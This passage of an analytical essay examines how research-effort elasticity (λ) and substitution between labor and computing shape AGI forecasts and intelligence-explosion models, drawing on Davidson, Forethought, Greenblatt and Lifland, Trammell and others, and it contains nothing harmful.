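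Calendar years can therefore be the right unit even if λ is high, as long as effort grows steadily and nobody knows the difficulty to within an order of magnitude. The forecaster only has to multiply the yearly chance by g/g₀. If extra effort makes no difference, calendar years are right without that adjustment.

The cancellation also requires λ to be the same in AI as in the typical field. If λ is half as high in AI, the forecast for 2036 falls from 8% to 5%, and if it is twice as high, the forecast rises to 11%. If it is 40% of the typical value, the lower λ exactly offsets AI's faster growth, and the unadjusted calendar-year forecast of 4% is correct. Testing this requirement means comparing λ between fields, which most studies of λ don't do.

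The result can also fail because of how a field begins. Davidson assumes that AI research was already growing steadily by 1956, which implies a small amount of earlier work. If AI and the typical field both start from nothing instead, AI adds 2.4 times as many 1% increases as the typical field from their 64th year to their 80th when λ is 1. The ratio is 2.0 when λ is 0.5, 1.4 when λ is 0.2, and 1 when λ is 0. A new field takes longer to settle into steady growth when λ is lower.

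Although λ cancels in both, failure raises the yearly chance of success under Cotton-Barratt's flat curve and lowers it under Davidson's formula. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt calculates that total spending growing at a rate f per year takes ln(y/z)/ln(1 + f) years to rise from z to y. At 11% growth, a hundredfold rise takes 44 years, so a 50% chance of success over that range is 1.1% a year. If half those years pass without success, the chance for the next year rises slightly, to about 1.5%, because part of the range has been ruled out. In Davidson's formula, the yearly chance falls because failure suggests that each 1% increase in spending is less likely to bring success than it seemed. The flat curve requires an upper limit on difficulty, so Davidson's version is safer unless there is a good reason to assume one.

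### When effort leaves its trend

Suppose AI research has been growing by 11% a year for a long time, then jumps to ten times its previous level and keeps growing by 11% a year. The forecaster still gives each 1% increase in elapsed effort the same chance of success. The table converts those increases into years of growth on the old trend.

| λ | First year after the jump | First ten years after the jump | Extra years gained in the long run |
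|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 15 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 28 | 22 |

The first year after the jump counts as seven ordinary years if λ is 1, but less than two if λ is 0.2. A forecaster looking only a few years ahead therefore needs to know λ. This applies to AI if the relevant researchers are the fast-growing staff of frontier companies, and less so if they are everyone who publishes on AI.

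In the long run, the jump is worth the same 22 years for any λ above 0. It eventually multiplies elapsed effort by 10^λ, compared with no jump, which adds λ × ln 10 to the logarithm of elapsed effort. The old trend added λg to that logarithm each year, so λ cancels again and the gain is ln 10 / g years. The gain takes longer to arrive when λ is lower.

λ also matters if effort stops growing. The next fifty years then add as many 1% increases as 18 years on the old trend if λ is 1, 25 if λ is 0.5 and 34 if λ is 0.2. A plateau does the most damage where growth in staff was doing the most good. Davidson, with λ at 1, gives an extreme illustration in which AI research grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is 67% after 150 years of effort and 41% after 1.2 million. Few people would accept that second number as a forecast, but it follows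 directly from counting percentage increases in a field that has stopped growing.

### How much sooner a larger program succeeds

A program that had been k times as large from the beginning gains no more than ln(k)/g years either, whatever the value of λ and however difficult the goal. Call this number of years τ. Since effort grows at a rate g, the larger program has the same staff in any year as the original program will have τ years later. By year t, its elapsed effort is therefore

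H(t + τ) − H(τ),

where H is the elapsed effort of the original program. This is always less than H(t + τ), so the larger program can never be a full τ years ahead. It falls short because it never did the work that the original program does in its first τ years. At 11% growth, τ is 6.6 years for a doubling and 22 years for a tenfold increase. The table shows the years saved on a goal that the original program would reach after 80 years.

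| λ | Constant staff, doubled | Growing staff, doubled | Growing staff, ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 11.9 |
| 0.25 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 23.4 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 6.6 | 22.0 |

The time saved depends strongly on λ when staff is constant. When staff is growing, it is nearly the same for any λ above about 0.25, so the disagreement between published estimates hardly matters for working out what a permanently larger field would have achieved. This assumes that staff keeps growing at the same rate in both programs. A budget increase that also raises the growth rate can save more time.

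Cotton-Barratt calculates that one extra dollar brings success forward by 1/R years, where R is spending in the year of success. If a field spends $5 billion in that year, an extra $5 million saves about nine hours. This assumes that λ is 1, so it doesn't matter when the field spends the money. If λ is 0.5 and prices are constant, a dollar spent when the field is a hundredth of its final size saves five times as much time as the formula predicts, because there is less crowding. A dollar spent in the final year saves half as much time as the formula predicts.

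### Adding a minimum duration

Under elapsed effort, a thousand people working for a day count as equivalent to some smaller number working for a year. For some research, no value of λ makes the two equivalent. According to Trammell, AI training runs and experiments include computations that can't start until earlier ones finish. More computing power allows more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips can shorten each one.

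Suppose a field advances in rounds, each building on the last. A round takes two years of serial work plus divisible work that would take the original staff eight years. If λ is 0.5 for the divisible work, a round lasts 2 + 8/E^0.5 years. The overall η is 0.5 times the share of the round spent on divisible work.

| Staff | Length of a round | Rounds per decade | Elapsed effort per decade, original staff = 1 | η |
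|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1.0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 4.5 years | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.8 years | 3.6 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 4.8 | 100 | 0.02 |

While the field is small, elapsed effort is a reasonable guide to the number of rounds. By the time the field has 10,000 times its original staff, elapsed effort per decade has risen a hundredfold, but the number of rounds per decade has risen less than fivefold. From then on, each round takes about two years whatever the budget, so the forecaster should count calendar time. The right unit can therefore change as a field grows. Trammell thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually constrained progress more than limits on parallel work have, but that those limits may matter much more if automation makes research inputs grow very quickly.

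Calendar years are the right unit only while the serial steps stay roughly the same length, and better tools can shorten them. If new tools halve the length of a round every decade, later decades contain more trials, so the forecaster should count rounds instead of years.

A fixed amount of necessary work causes a different problem. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a task has a predictable part of 1,000 units and another part that could take anything from one unit to a million, with the same chance for each doubling. Increasing total effort from 500 units to 1,000 then has no chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 has a 50% chance, and going from 2,000 to 4,000 only 8%. The rule of equal chances per doubling is badly wrong around the point where the fixed part ends, and works again only well beyond it. If building AGI includes a known requirement of this kind, such as a minimum amount of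 computing, failures from before anyone could meet it are no evidence about the rest of the problem. This is an argument for starting the count late, whichever unit the forecaster uses.

### Averaging forecasts instead of exponents

Nobody knows λ for AI research precisely, and calculating with a middle value will usually give the wrong answer, because time to success and the chance of success don't vary linearly with λ. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a ten-year project gets ten times the staff. It will take either ten years or one, an average of 5.5. The middle value of 0.5 gives 3.2 years, which is much too optimistic as an average.

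Forecasts of AGI also differ depending on whether we average the forecasts for different values of the exponent λ or make one forecast using the average λ. With an equal chance per unit of effort and the typical-field prior, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if λ is 0 and 73% if λ is 1. The average is 38%, but the forecast for a λ of 0.5 is 31%. With the scale-free rule, using the average λ gives a forecast that is too high instead of too low, at 57% compared with an average of 51%. We therefore can't correct the error by always adjusting in the same direction.

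As in Davidson's mixture, the weights also have to shift because AGI did not arrive by 2020. The version with a λ of 1 had given AGI a 62% chance of arriving by then, far more than the version with a λ of 0. If the two versions began with equal weights, the first should now have 32% and the second 68%, which lowers the combined forecast from 38% to 26%.

Davidson uses a simple example to show why keeping the weights fixed is inconsistent. A button is equally likely to make a sound on half of all presses or to never make one. Three presses must therefore have at least a 50% chance of all being silent. But someone who keeps the weights fixed gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, and so gives three silent presses a probability of only 42%. Each silent press should raise the probability that the button never makes a sound.

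A forecaster who doesn't know whether the chance of success is equal per unit of effort or per 1% increase in effort can average over those two assumptions too. If λ is 0.5, the forecasts for 2036 are 31% and 8%, respectively. The failure to reach AGI by 2020 barely changes the weights, because the chance of AGI by then was 34% under the first assumption and 35% under the second. Weights that start equal therefore stay almost equal, and the combined forecast is 20%.

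## Estimates for AI research since 2023

Calendar years and researcher-years are about equally good units when λ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Many recent estimates for AI research fall in or near that range, but they measure effort in different ways. Some count people, some count people and computers together, some count money, and one counts software tests. The table shows the effect of a lasting tenfold or thousandfold increase in effort.

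| λ | Rate of progress with ten times the effort | Ten-year project with ten times the effort | Rate of progress with a thousand times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.4 times | 7.2 years | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 6.3 years | 4.0 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 4.0 years | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 2.0 years | 126 times |

### From 0.7 to 0.4

In 2023 Davidson published a model of how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of all work tasks to automating all of them. It set λ at 0.7 for research on both chips and software. Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed the model, thought this was much too high and pointed out that Davidson's source didn't support it. That source, a 2020 study of machine learning by Tamay Besiroglu, estimated λ at 0.02 to 0.13 and mentioned Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2 as a contrast. With λ at 0.13, ten times the effort speeds up progress by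 35%.

Kannegieter also expected AI research to be unusually wasteful, because inexperienced investors were funding it and rival companies and countries were duplicating one another's work. A commenter replied that most research fields have these problems. These problems also wouldn't lower λ unless the share of research wasted grew with the size of the field.

Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's model moved the most likely date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. With other settings, the delay was only two or three years. The delay is short partly because companies in the model can also make AI more capable by buying more chips, which requires no research.

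Davidson later lowered his median estimate for λ to about 0.4. He said there was little evidence to determine the value, and that Besiroglu saw some support for values as low as 0.2. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that at 0.4, a thousand researchers of average skill would accomplish only as much as one such researcher working 16 times faster. At 0.2, they would match one researcher working four times faster, which Greenblatt found even harder to believe.

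A constant exponent is only an approximation, and the objection is strongest against using one for the whole range from a single researcher to a thousand. Greenblatt thought 0.4 was quite plausible for the last part of that range, which would make a thousand researchers equal to a hundred working 2.5 times faster. For increases of the size AI companies are likely to make, his median was about 0.55.

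Greenblatt then suggested that he and Davidson might mean different things by λ. He was comparing many researchers with a few fast ones, while Davidson's figure seemed to include the effect of limited computing power. In that case, they hardly disagree. If λ is 0.55 when people and computers increase together, and people provide 73% of the research input, then adding people alone has an elasticity of 0.55 × 0.73, or 0.4.

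### A measured value from computer chess

The best-measured λ for software comes from Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by the fall in the computing needed to play at a given strength. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes. The number of daily tests varied much more independently of progress than research effort does in most fields, so they could separate λ from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

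They estimated λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% range of about 0.24 to 0.55 and excludes 0.2 and 0.7. A λ of 0 fits the data significantly worse. They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. Allowing λ to differ from 0 made the remaining data about 16 times as probable, which they considered only a slight advantage.

The main difficulty is that Fishtest measures experiments rather than people. If the number of developers doubled without more computers, proposed changes would wait longer for a test. Doubling the computers instead might mostly add tests of small variations on existing ideas. The estimate of 0.39 for tests could therefore be higher or lower than the value for developers.

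The amount of testing may also depend on how well the work is going, which could bias λ in either direction. Erdil and colleagues found no outside cause of changes in testing that they could use to correct for this. Chess also has an unusually clear measure of success, so developers can quickly discard changes that don't help. The Stockfish evidence for a λ near 0.4 is still better than any evidence for the 0.7 estimate.

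### Values above 1

Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for four other kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. The median estimate is above 1 for all four, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.

| Field | Median λ | 90% range for λ | Median r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 | 1.44 |
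| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 | 1.58 |
| Logic solvers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 | 1.08 |
| Assumption before any data | 1.00 | 0.08 to 12.7 | 1.00 |

These medians are weak evidence for a high λ. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation of progress, the average speed at which efficiency improved over several years. They combined it with a very broad starting assumption whose median was 1, and the results stayed close to that assumption. A λ of 1.41 would mean that ten times as many researchers make progress 26 times faster, which a single observation can't support.

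The last column, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It equals λ/(1 − φ), which economists can estimate from steady growth even when they can't separate λ from φ. In computer vision λ and r are both about 1.4, so they are easy to confuse. But an r of 1.4 is also consistent with a λ of 0.4 and a φ of 0.71, and with those values ten times the effort speeds up progress by a factor of 2.5 instead of 25. Anyone who uses 1.4 for λ should check that it isn't an estimate of r.

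Even r is hard to estimate from growth rates alone. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, a ratio of 2.4, but the full model gave an r of about 0.8.

Most of the interest in r comes from the question of whether AI systems that do AI research would make progress faster and faster. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, explains the idea with an example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and after two months its two papers have made the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in 1.5 months, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

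The example assumes that two systems write twice as many papers as one, which means λ is 1. If λ is 0.4, the two together write only 1.32 papers a month. The three papers then take 2.3 months, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. When researchers calculate r from the growth of a field and the improvement in its software, any crowding in that field has already lowered the result, so crowding isn't a reason to reduce published estimates of r further.

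Forethought's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computing power stays fixed. The second range is much lower because the numbers of researchers and computers both grew every year in the past, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the computers.

### People and computing power together

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats computing power as a second input. Let L be research labor and C the computing power available for experiments. The combined research input is

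R = L^α × C^(1−α),

and the rate of progress is proportional to R^λ. Forethought sets λ at 0.6 and α, the share that labor contributes, at 0.5. Ten times as much of both inputs makes progress 4.0 times faster. Ten times as much labor with the same computers makes it only 2.0 times faster, because the elasticity for labor alone is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. The simulations let this last figure vary from 0.15 to 0.6, and Forethought describes the results as significantly influenced by guesswork.

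For counting past trials, 0.6 is the more relevant of the two values, since AI researchers have had more computing power almost every year. But 0.6 is a joint elasticity, so a forecaster who uses it has to include the growth of computing power as well, rather than raise only the number of researchers to the power 0.6.

Forecasters who start from spending need an elasticity for money. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), for example, simulates how investment in chips and research leads to automation and economic growth, and lets users choose the returns to research spending. If λ is 0.4 and 1% more money buys only 0.35% more effective research effort, the elasticity for money is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14, the lowest value in the first table. Goolsbee's wage estimates imply that extra money buys much more effort than this, and would give an elasticity of 0.27 to 0.31.

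Forethought estimates that making researchers think faster speeds up progress more than increasing their number by the same factor. It considers a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally skilled AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Thinking 30 times faster speeds it up by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher can finish one step before starting the next and doesn't interfere with anyone else's work. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times faster.

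Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about the same scenario. They expected computing power for experiments to become a bottleneck, but their estimates of the overall speed-up in AI progress still ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. When they were asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean rose to 14. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software, so it converts the two means into software speed-ups of 10 and 28.

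We can use the answers to work out a rough elasticity for adding researchers. If faster thinking accounts for a factor of 5.5, having 30 times as many researchers accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8 or 5.1, depending on how the interviewers asked the question. The elasticity is then 0.18 or 0.48. This gap is wide, given that the same five people answered both versions of the question, and none of them had ever seen such a company.

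Interviews for *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI development, suggest that computing power matters less than Forethought assumes. The researchers interviewed thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, which implies an elasticity of 0.22 for computing power. The formula behind the 15-fold speed-up uses an elasticity of 0.5, so the same cut would slow progress by 68%.

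### When people can't replace computers

Forethought's formula has another important assumption, that extra labor can always make up for a shortage of computers at the same rate of exchange in percentage terms. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more computing per researcher. Forethought sets σ at 1. If σ is lower, labor and computing are poor substitutes, and the scarcer one limits progress. The general formula, with equal shares at the start, is

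R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The elasticity of progress with respect to people alone is λ times labor's current share, which is L^ρ / (L^ρ + C^ρ). In the table, λ is 0.6 and computing power stays fixed.

| Researchers | Rate of progress, σ = 0.5 | Rate of progress, σ = 1 | Rate of progress, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times as many | 1.5 times | 4.0 times | 7.7 times |
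| 1,000 times as many | 1.5 times | 7.9 times | 28.5 times |

The elasticity for people starts at 0.3 in all three columns. If σ is 0.5, it falls to 0.05 when the company has ten times as many researchers, and to less than 0.01 when it has a hundred times as many. Adding researchers can then never make progress more than 1.52 times faster. If σ is 2, the elasticity rises toward 0.6 as the company adds researchers, because it needs computers less and less. Two studies could therefore find the same elasticity for a small increase in staff but imply very different effects for a large one.

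With these shares, no amount of labor would give the company a tenfold speed-up unless σ was above about 0.85, so the interviewed researchers can't have had a σ of 0.5 in mind. Their warning about bottlenecks and their numerical estimates are consistent only if limited computing power slows progress without stopping it.

### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland approached the same question by imagining research with much less labor. They compared three companies with the same total computing power, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

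| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at today's leading companies | Mixed, after rapid hiring | As good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. SlowCorp reverses the change, giving its human researchers only a week to work, compared with a year at NormalCorp, an ordinary human company. If computing power alone limits progress, SlowCorp should achieve about as much in its week as NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland found that hard to believe. They guessed that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp. By symmetry,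 AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess was 20 times.

The thought experiment increases staff 50-fold but decreases it only fivefold, to allow for crowding. In its calculation, growing from 800 people to 4,000 with an exponent of 0.7 gives roughly the same gain as growing from 4,000 to 200,000 with an exponent of 0.3. Over the whole 250-fold increase, the average exponent is 0.42, close to the value Greenblatt had found implausible when applied all the way down to one person. But these exponents are assumptions that make the comparison fair, so the thought experiment isn't a separate estimate of λ.

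It also changes speed, headcount and skill all at once. The AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, treats "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments) separately from the amount of labor. In that model, a researcher three standard deviations above the median has ideas about 3.7 times as valuable. If a whole company improved that much and its progress rose in proportion, the gain would equal that from hiring 26 times as many people at a λ of 0.4. A large part of AutomatedCorp's advantage could therefore come from skill and speed, even if extra headcount added very little.

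One objection is that NormalCorp may already have roughly the right balance of labor and computing, so losing labor would hurt it more than gaining labor would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat crop, but a hundred times as much water adds little to it. Greenblatt and Lifland replied that researchers had increased their computing power more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without reaching a point where more of it stopped helping. They also imagined aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. To the aliens, a company working at human speed would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could argue that their own companies already had the right balance. Unless the speed of human thought is special, the step from alien speed to human speed and the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring similar gains.

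### What counts as an experiment

Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* disputed the ten-million-fold increase more than any other point. One argued that the bottleneck was the number of experiments near the scale of the largest AI systems, and that this number had hardly grown since 2012. If a company has a thousand times as much computing power but its largest system takes a thousand times as much to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. In that case, its researchers have never had the abundance of computing power that Greenblatt and Lifland described.

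Greenblatt replied that researchers can probably learn a good deal about large systems from small experiments. A company short of computing power could also aim for a smaller system and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that using a thousandth of the computing for the final training run would cancel out a little over four years of improvements in algorithms, which very fast researchers might soon make up.

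Other commenters doubted that small experiments were so informative. Researchers could hardly have developed tool use or step-by-step reasoning on the small language models of 2019, which weren't capable enough to learn either one. Many ideas help small systems but fail in large ones. One commenter, who had not worked at an AI company, guessed that these companies usually test new training methods with at least 1% of the computing planned for the final run.

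Several objections concerned SlowCorp. It has 625,000 chips per researcher, and its staff would have no established way to use them. A company that had always had so many chips and so little labor would have developed automatic searches and more parallel training methods. SlowCorp would then do better than it first seems, and by the same argument AutomatedCorp would gain less. Another commenter suggested giving SlowCorp's staff one four-hour session a year for 50 years, with 200,000 chips running throughout. This version seemed likely to achieve much more than the original, which suggests that part of the original intuition comes from how hard it is to run any large experiment within a week.

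The objection most relevant to λ came from a commenter who said that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and who expected a speed-up of 10 times instead of 20. Greenblatt answered that with an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would increase speed only about fivefold, but the AI researchers also think 50 times faster. The estimate of 20 therefore depends more on thinking speed than on headcount. It could still hold if λ is low, but not if σ is low, since faster thinkers also have to wait for experiments.

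Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on four AI companies and got opposite results depending on how they counted computing power. Labor and computing power looked like good substitutes when they counted all of it, but σ was about 0 when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest systems. A σ of 0 means that extra people can't replace experiments.

The answers differ so much because of prices. Chips became cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more computing per researcher, which is what we would expect if σ is high. But full-scale experiments became more expensive, because the largest systems grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies mostly didn't replace those experiments with people, which is what we would expect if σ is low. The true value is probably between the two answers, because researchers can learn some of what they need from small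 experiments, but not all of it. Four companies are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as companies buying more chips because investors offered them more money.

### The case for running experiments

Both answers come from companies that chose their own staff and computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill called for experiments instead. In the simplest design, some groups of researchers would get four times as many people, some four times as much computing power, some both, and the rest neither.

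The groups with four times as much of both inputs would give the joint λ, the groups with only more people would give labor's elasticity, and comparing all four kinds of group would give σ. If the joint gain is larger than the product of the two separate gains, labor and computing are poor substitutes, and if it is smaller, σ is above 1.

A commenter on the essay liked the spirit of the proposal but doubted it was feasible, and struggled to think of useful data that machine learning research didn't already provide. The commenter would rather study what prevents AI from automating particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty in learning continuously. That research could show when AI will be able to replace a researcher, but not how much a thousand replacements would achieve.

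The doubt about feasibility is reasonable, because the differences to detect are small. With a λ of 0.6 and equal shares, groups with four times as many people and the same computers would progress 1.33 times faster if σ is 0.5, 1.52 times faster if it is 1, and 1.63 times faster if it is 2. If results typically varied by about 30% between groups of the same kind, distinguishing a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 2 would take around 34 ordinary groups and 34 enlarged ones. With five people in each ordinary group and twenty in each enlarged one, the experiment would need 850 researchers working on comparable problems for long enough to make measurable progress. Groups of AI agents would cost far less, and an experimenter could give every group identical skills and the same problem.

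## Ceilings on parallel research and what large groups of AI agents show

If λ is 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress 251 times faster and finish a ten-year project in two weeks. A billion times as many would finish it in 22 hours. Nobody has measured λ over increases of that size, but models of automated AI research often hold it constant however many copies of an AI researcher a company runs. Trammell argues that λ can't stay constant, because the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

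### The scarcer of two inputs

In Trammell's account, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities. One is raw input, such as people, AI agents and computers. The other is "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let researchers divide a project, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell's examples are a simulator good enough for engineers to test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

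We can add this limit to Jones's production function. If P is the most effort that current tools can divide, a simple version is

dA/dt = δ × min(E, P)^λ × A^φ.

η still equals λ while effort E is below the ceiling P, but it falls to 0 above P, where more effort no longer shortens the program. If λ is 0.5 and a program is already at half its ceiling, ten times the effort shortens it by a factor of only 1.41, which is an average η of 0.15.

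The real limit is probably more gradual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to divide for each group added later. λ would then fall steadily as the population grew.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. One is that training runs and experiments contain steps that must happen one after another. A company can't avoid these steps by trying every possible model at once, because even with one bit per parameter, a model with ten trillion parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings.

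The second reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can make different plans and learn from one another's results. AI agents have an advantage because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and Trammell expects a large one-time gain from switching to them. But copies of one model also share its biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Scherer saw the same problem in parallel teams that follow the same leaders.

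No large research field has clearly grown so big that extra people stopped helping. This fits Trammell's view that such limits have seldom been the main constraint so far. If he is right, the ceiling matters little for counting the trials since 1956, but much more for forecasts in which research effort grows far faster than it ever has.

### Three cases

Once AI systems do all AI research, better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips, and they improve the software further. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

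- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling never matters and the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, though more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

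The table gives results for these cases, using the simple formula above with λ and φ both set to 0.5. Technology starts out doubling every year, and the ceiling starts out equal to the research input. Each 1% improvement in technology lets the company run 1.5% more AI researchers.

| Rise in the ceiling for each 1% improvement in technology | Time until technology is 1,000 times better | Long-run growth |
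|---|---|---|
| 1.5% or more | 4.7 years | infinite after 5.8 years |
| 1.2% | 7.2 years | infinite after 14.4 years |
| 1% | 10.0 years | doubles every year |
| 0.6% | 21.5 years | slows down |

The last row shows a fourth case, in which the ceiling rises too slowly even for steady growth. An infinite value means only that the model no longer describes anything real by then. Over the first thousandfold improvement, the first two cases differ by about two and a half years, which would be hard to detect early on.

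We can't tell from past growth rates which row applies. If software has improved faster than the research inputs behind it, the usual model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's model this rules out only the case where progress would have slowed anyway. We would need to know how quickly research effort raises the ceiling, which economists have barely studied.

### A minimum time between rounds

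Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a related limit in the "generation time", the time each round of improvement takes. In the standard equations, progress feeds back continuously, but in practice a company has to build and test one AI system before that system can help build the next. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

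For example, if the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. But if no round can take less than a month, the first four take 22.5 months and the rest take a month each, so only 41 rounds fit into five years. After the fourth round, a forecaster should count one round per month, however many AI researchers the company runs.

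Growth can be very fast even with a minimum generation time, because each round may bring a larger improvement than the last. Ord points out that some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if A improves at a rate of A × log(A), the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a model in which new AI systems start to help with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents infinite growth. In their example without a delay, software at first doubles roughly every 4.5 months and reaches infinity after about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings achieved so far would itself eventually double about every six months, which most people would still call an explosion.

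The example from Li and colleagues uses a λ of 1.4, close to the estimate for computer vision that Erdil and colleagues based on a single observation of progress. λ also determines how much a project slows if a company diverts some of its research effort, for instance to safety work. Under the formula T = Q/E^λ, diverting a constant share s multiplies the time to a fixed goal by (1 − s)^(−λ). Diverting 20% makes the project 37% longer if λ is 1.4, but only 9% longer if λ is 0.4. The same multiplier applies to the time to infinity in a model without delays, because the diversion slows every step by the same proportion. In the example from Li and colleagues, diverting 20% would lengthen that time from about 17 months to 23.

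### Tasks that machines can't do

Automation has a different limit if AI systems can do only some of the tasks that research requires. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a range of tasks that are all needed, so that a shortage of one holds back the rest. (This is not the Charles Jones of the production function.) Machines can do a share γ of the tasks, at C times the cost-effectiveness of people. For a given budget, research then proceeds faster than with people alone by a factor of

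[γ × C^(σ−1) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/(1−σ)),

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below 1. The table uses a σ of 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines 10 times as cost-effective as people | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 times faster | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 9.6 times | 84 times | 10,000 times |

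In Jones's model, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of research spending. That share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory shifts money to the tasks that still need people. With half the tasks automated and a σ of 0.5, the share is 50% when machines and people are equally cost-effective, and 9% when machines are a hundred times more cost-effective.

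The limit in Jones's model is on machines, not on parallel work, since doubling the whole research budget doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1 for money). Trammell's ceiling applies even when every task is automated and every input grows together. The two limits can therefore add to each other, and a model that includes only one may be too optimistic.

Karthik Tadepalli derives the same limit on automation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, unlimited computing power could make research capacity 5.9 times larger if AI can do half the tasks, and 366 times larger if it can do 90%. Crowding reduces the effect on progress, so at a λ of 0.4 a 366-fold increase makes progress only about 11 times faster. Tadepalli objects to models without such a limit because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford,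 who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Still, the share of tasks that AI can do seems to be growing quickly. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and in 80% of them the efficiency of AI systems limits progress more than the tasks they can't do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's model assumes that λ is constant, and none of these results test that assumption.

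### How much sooner a group of agents finishes

Several research teams have varied the number of AI agents working on one problem. These experiments come closer to measuring η directly than any available evidence on human researchers, because every agent can have the same skills and start from the same point.

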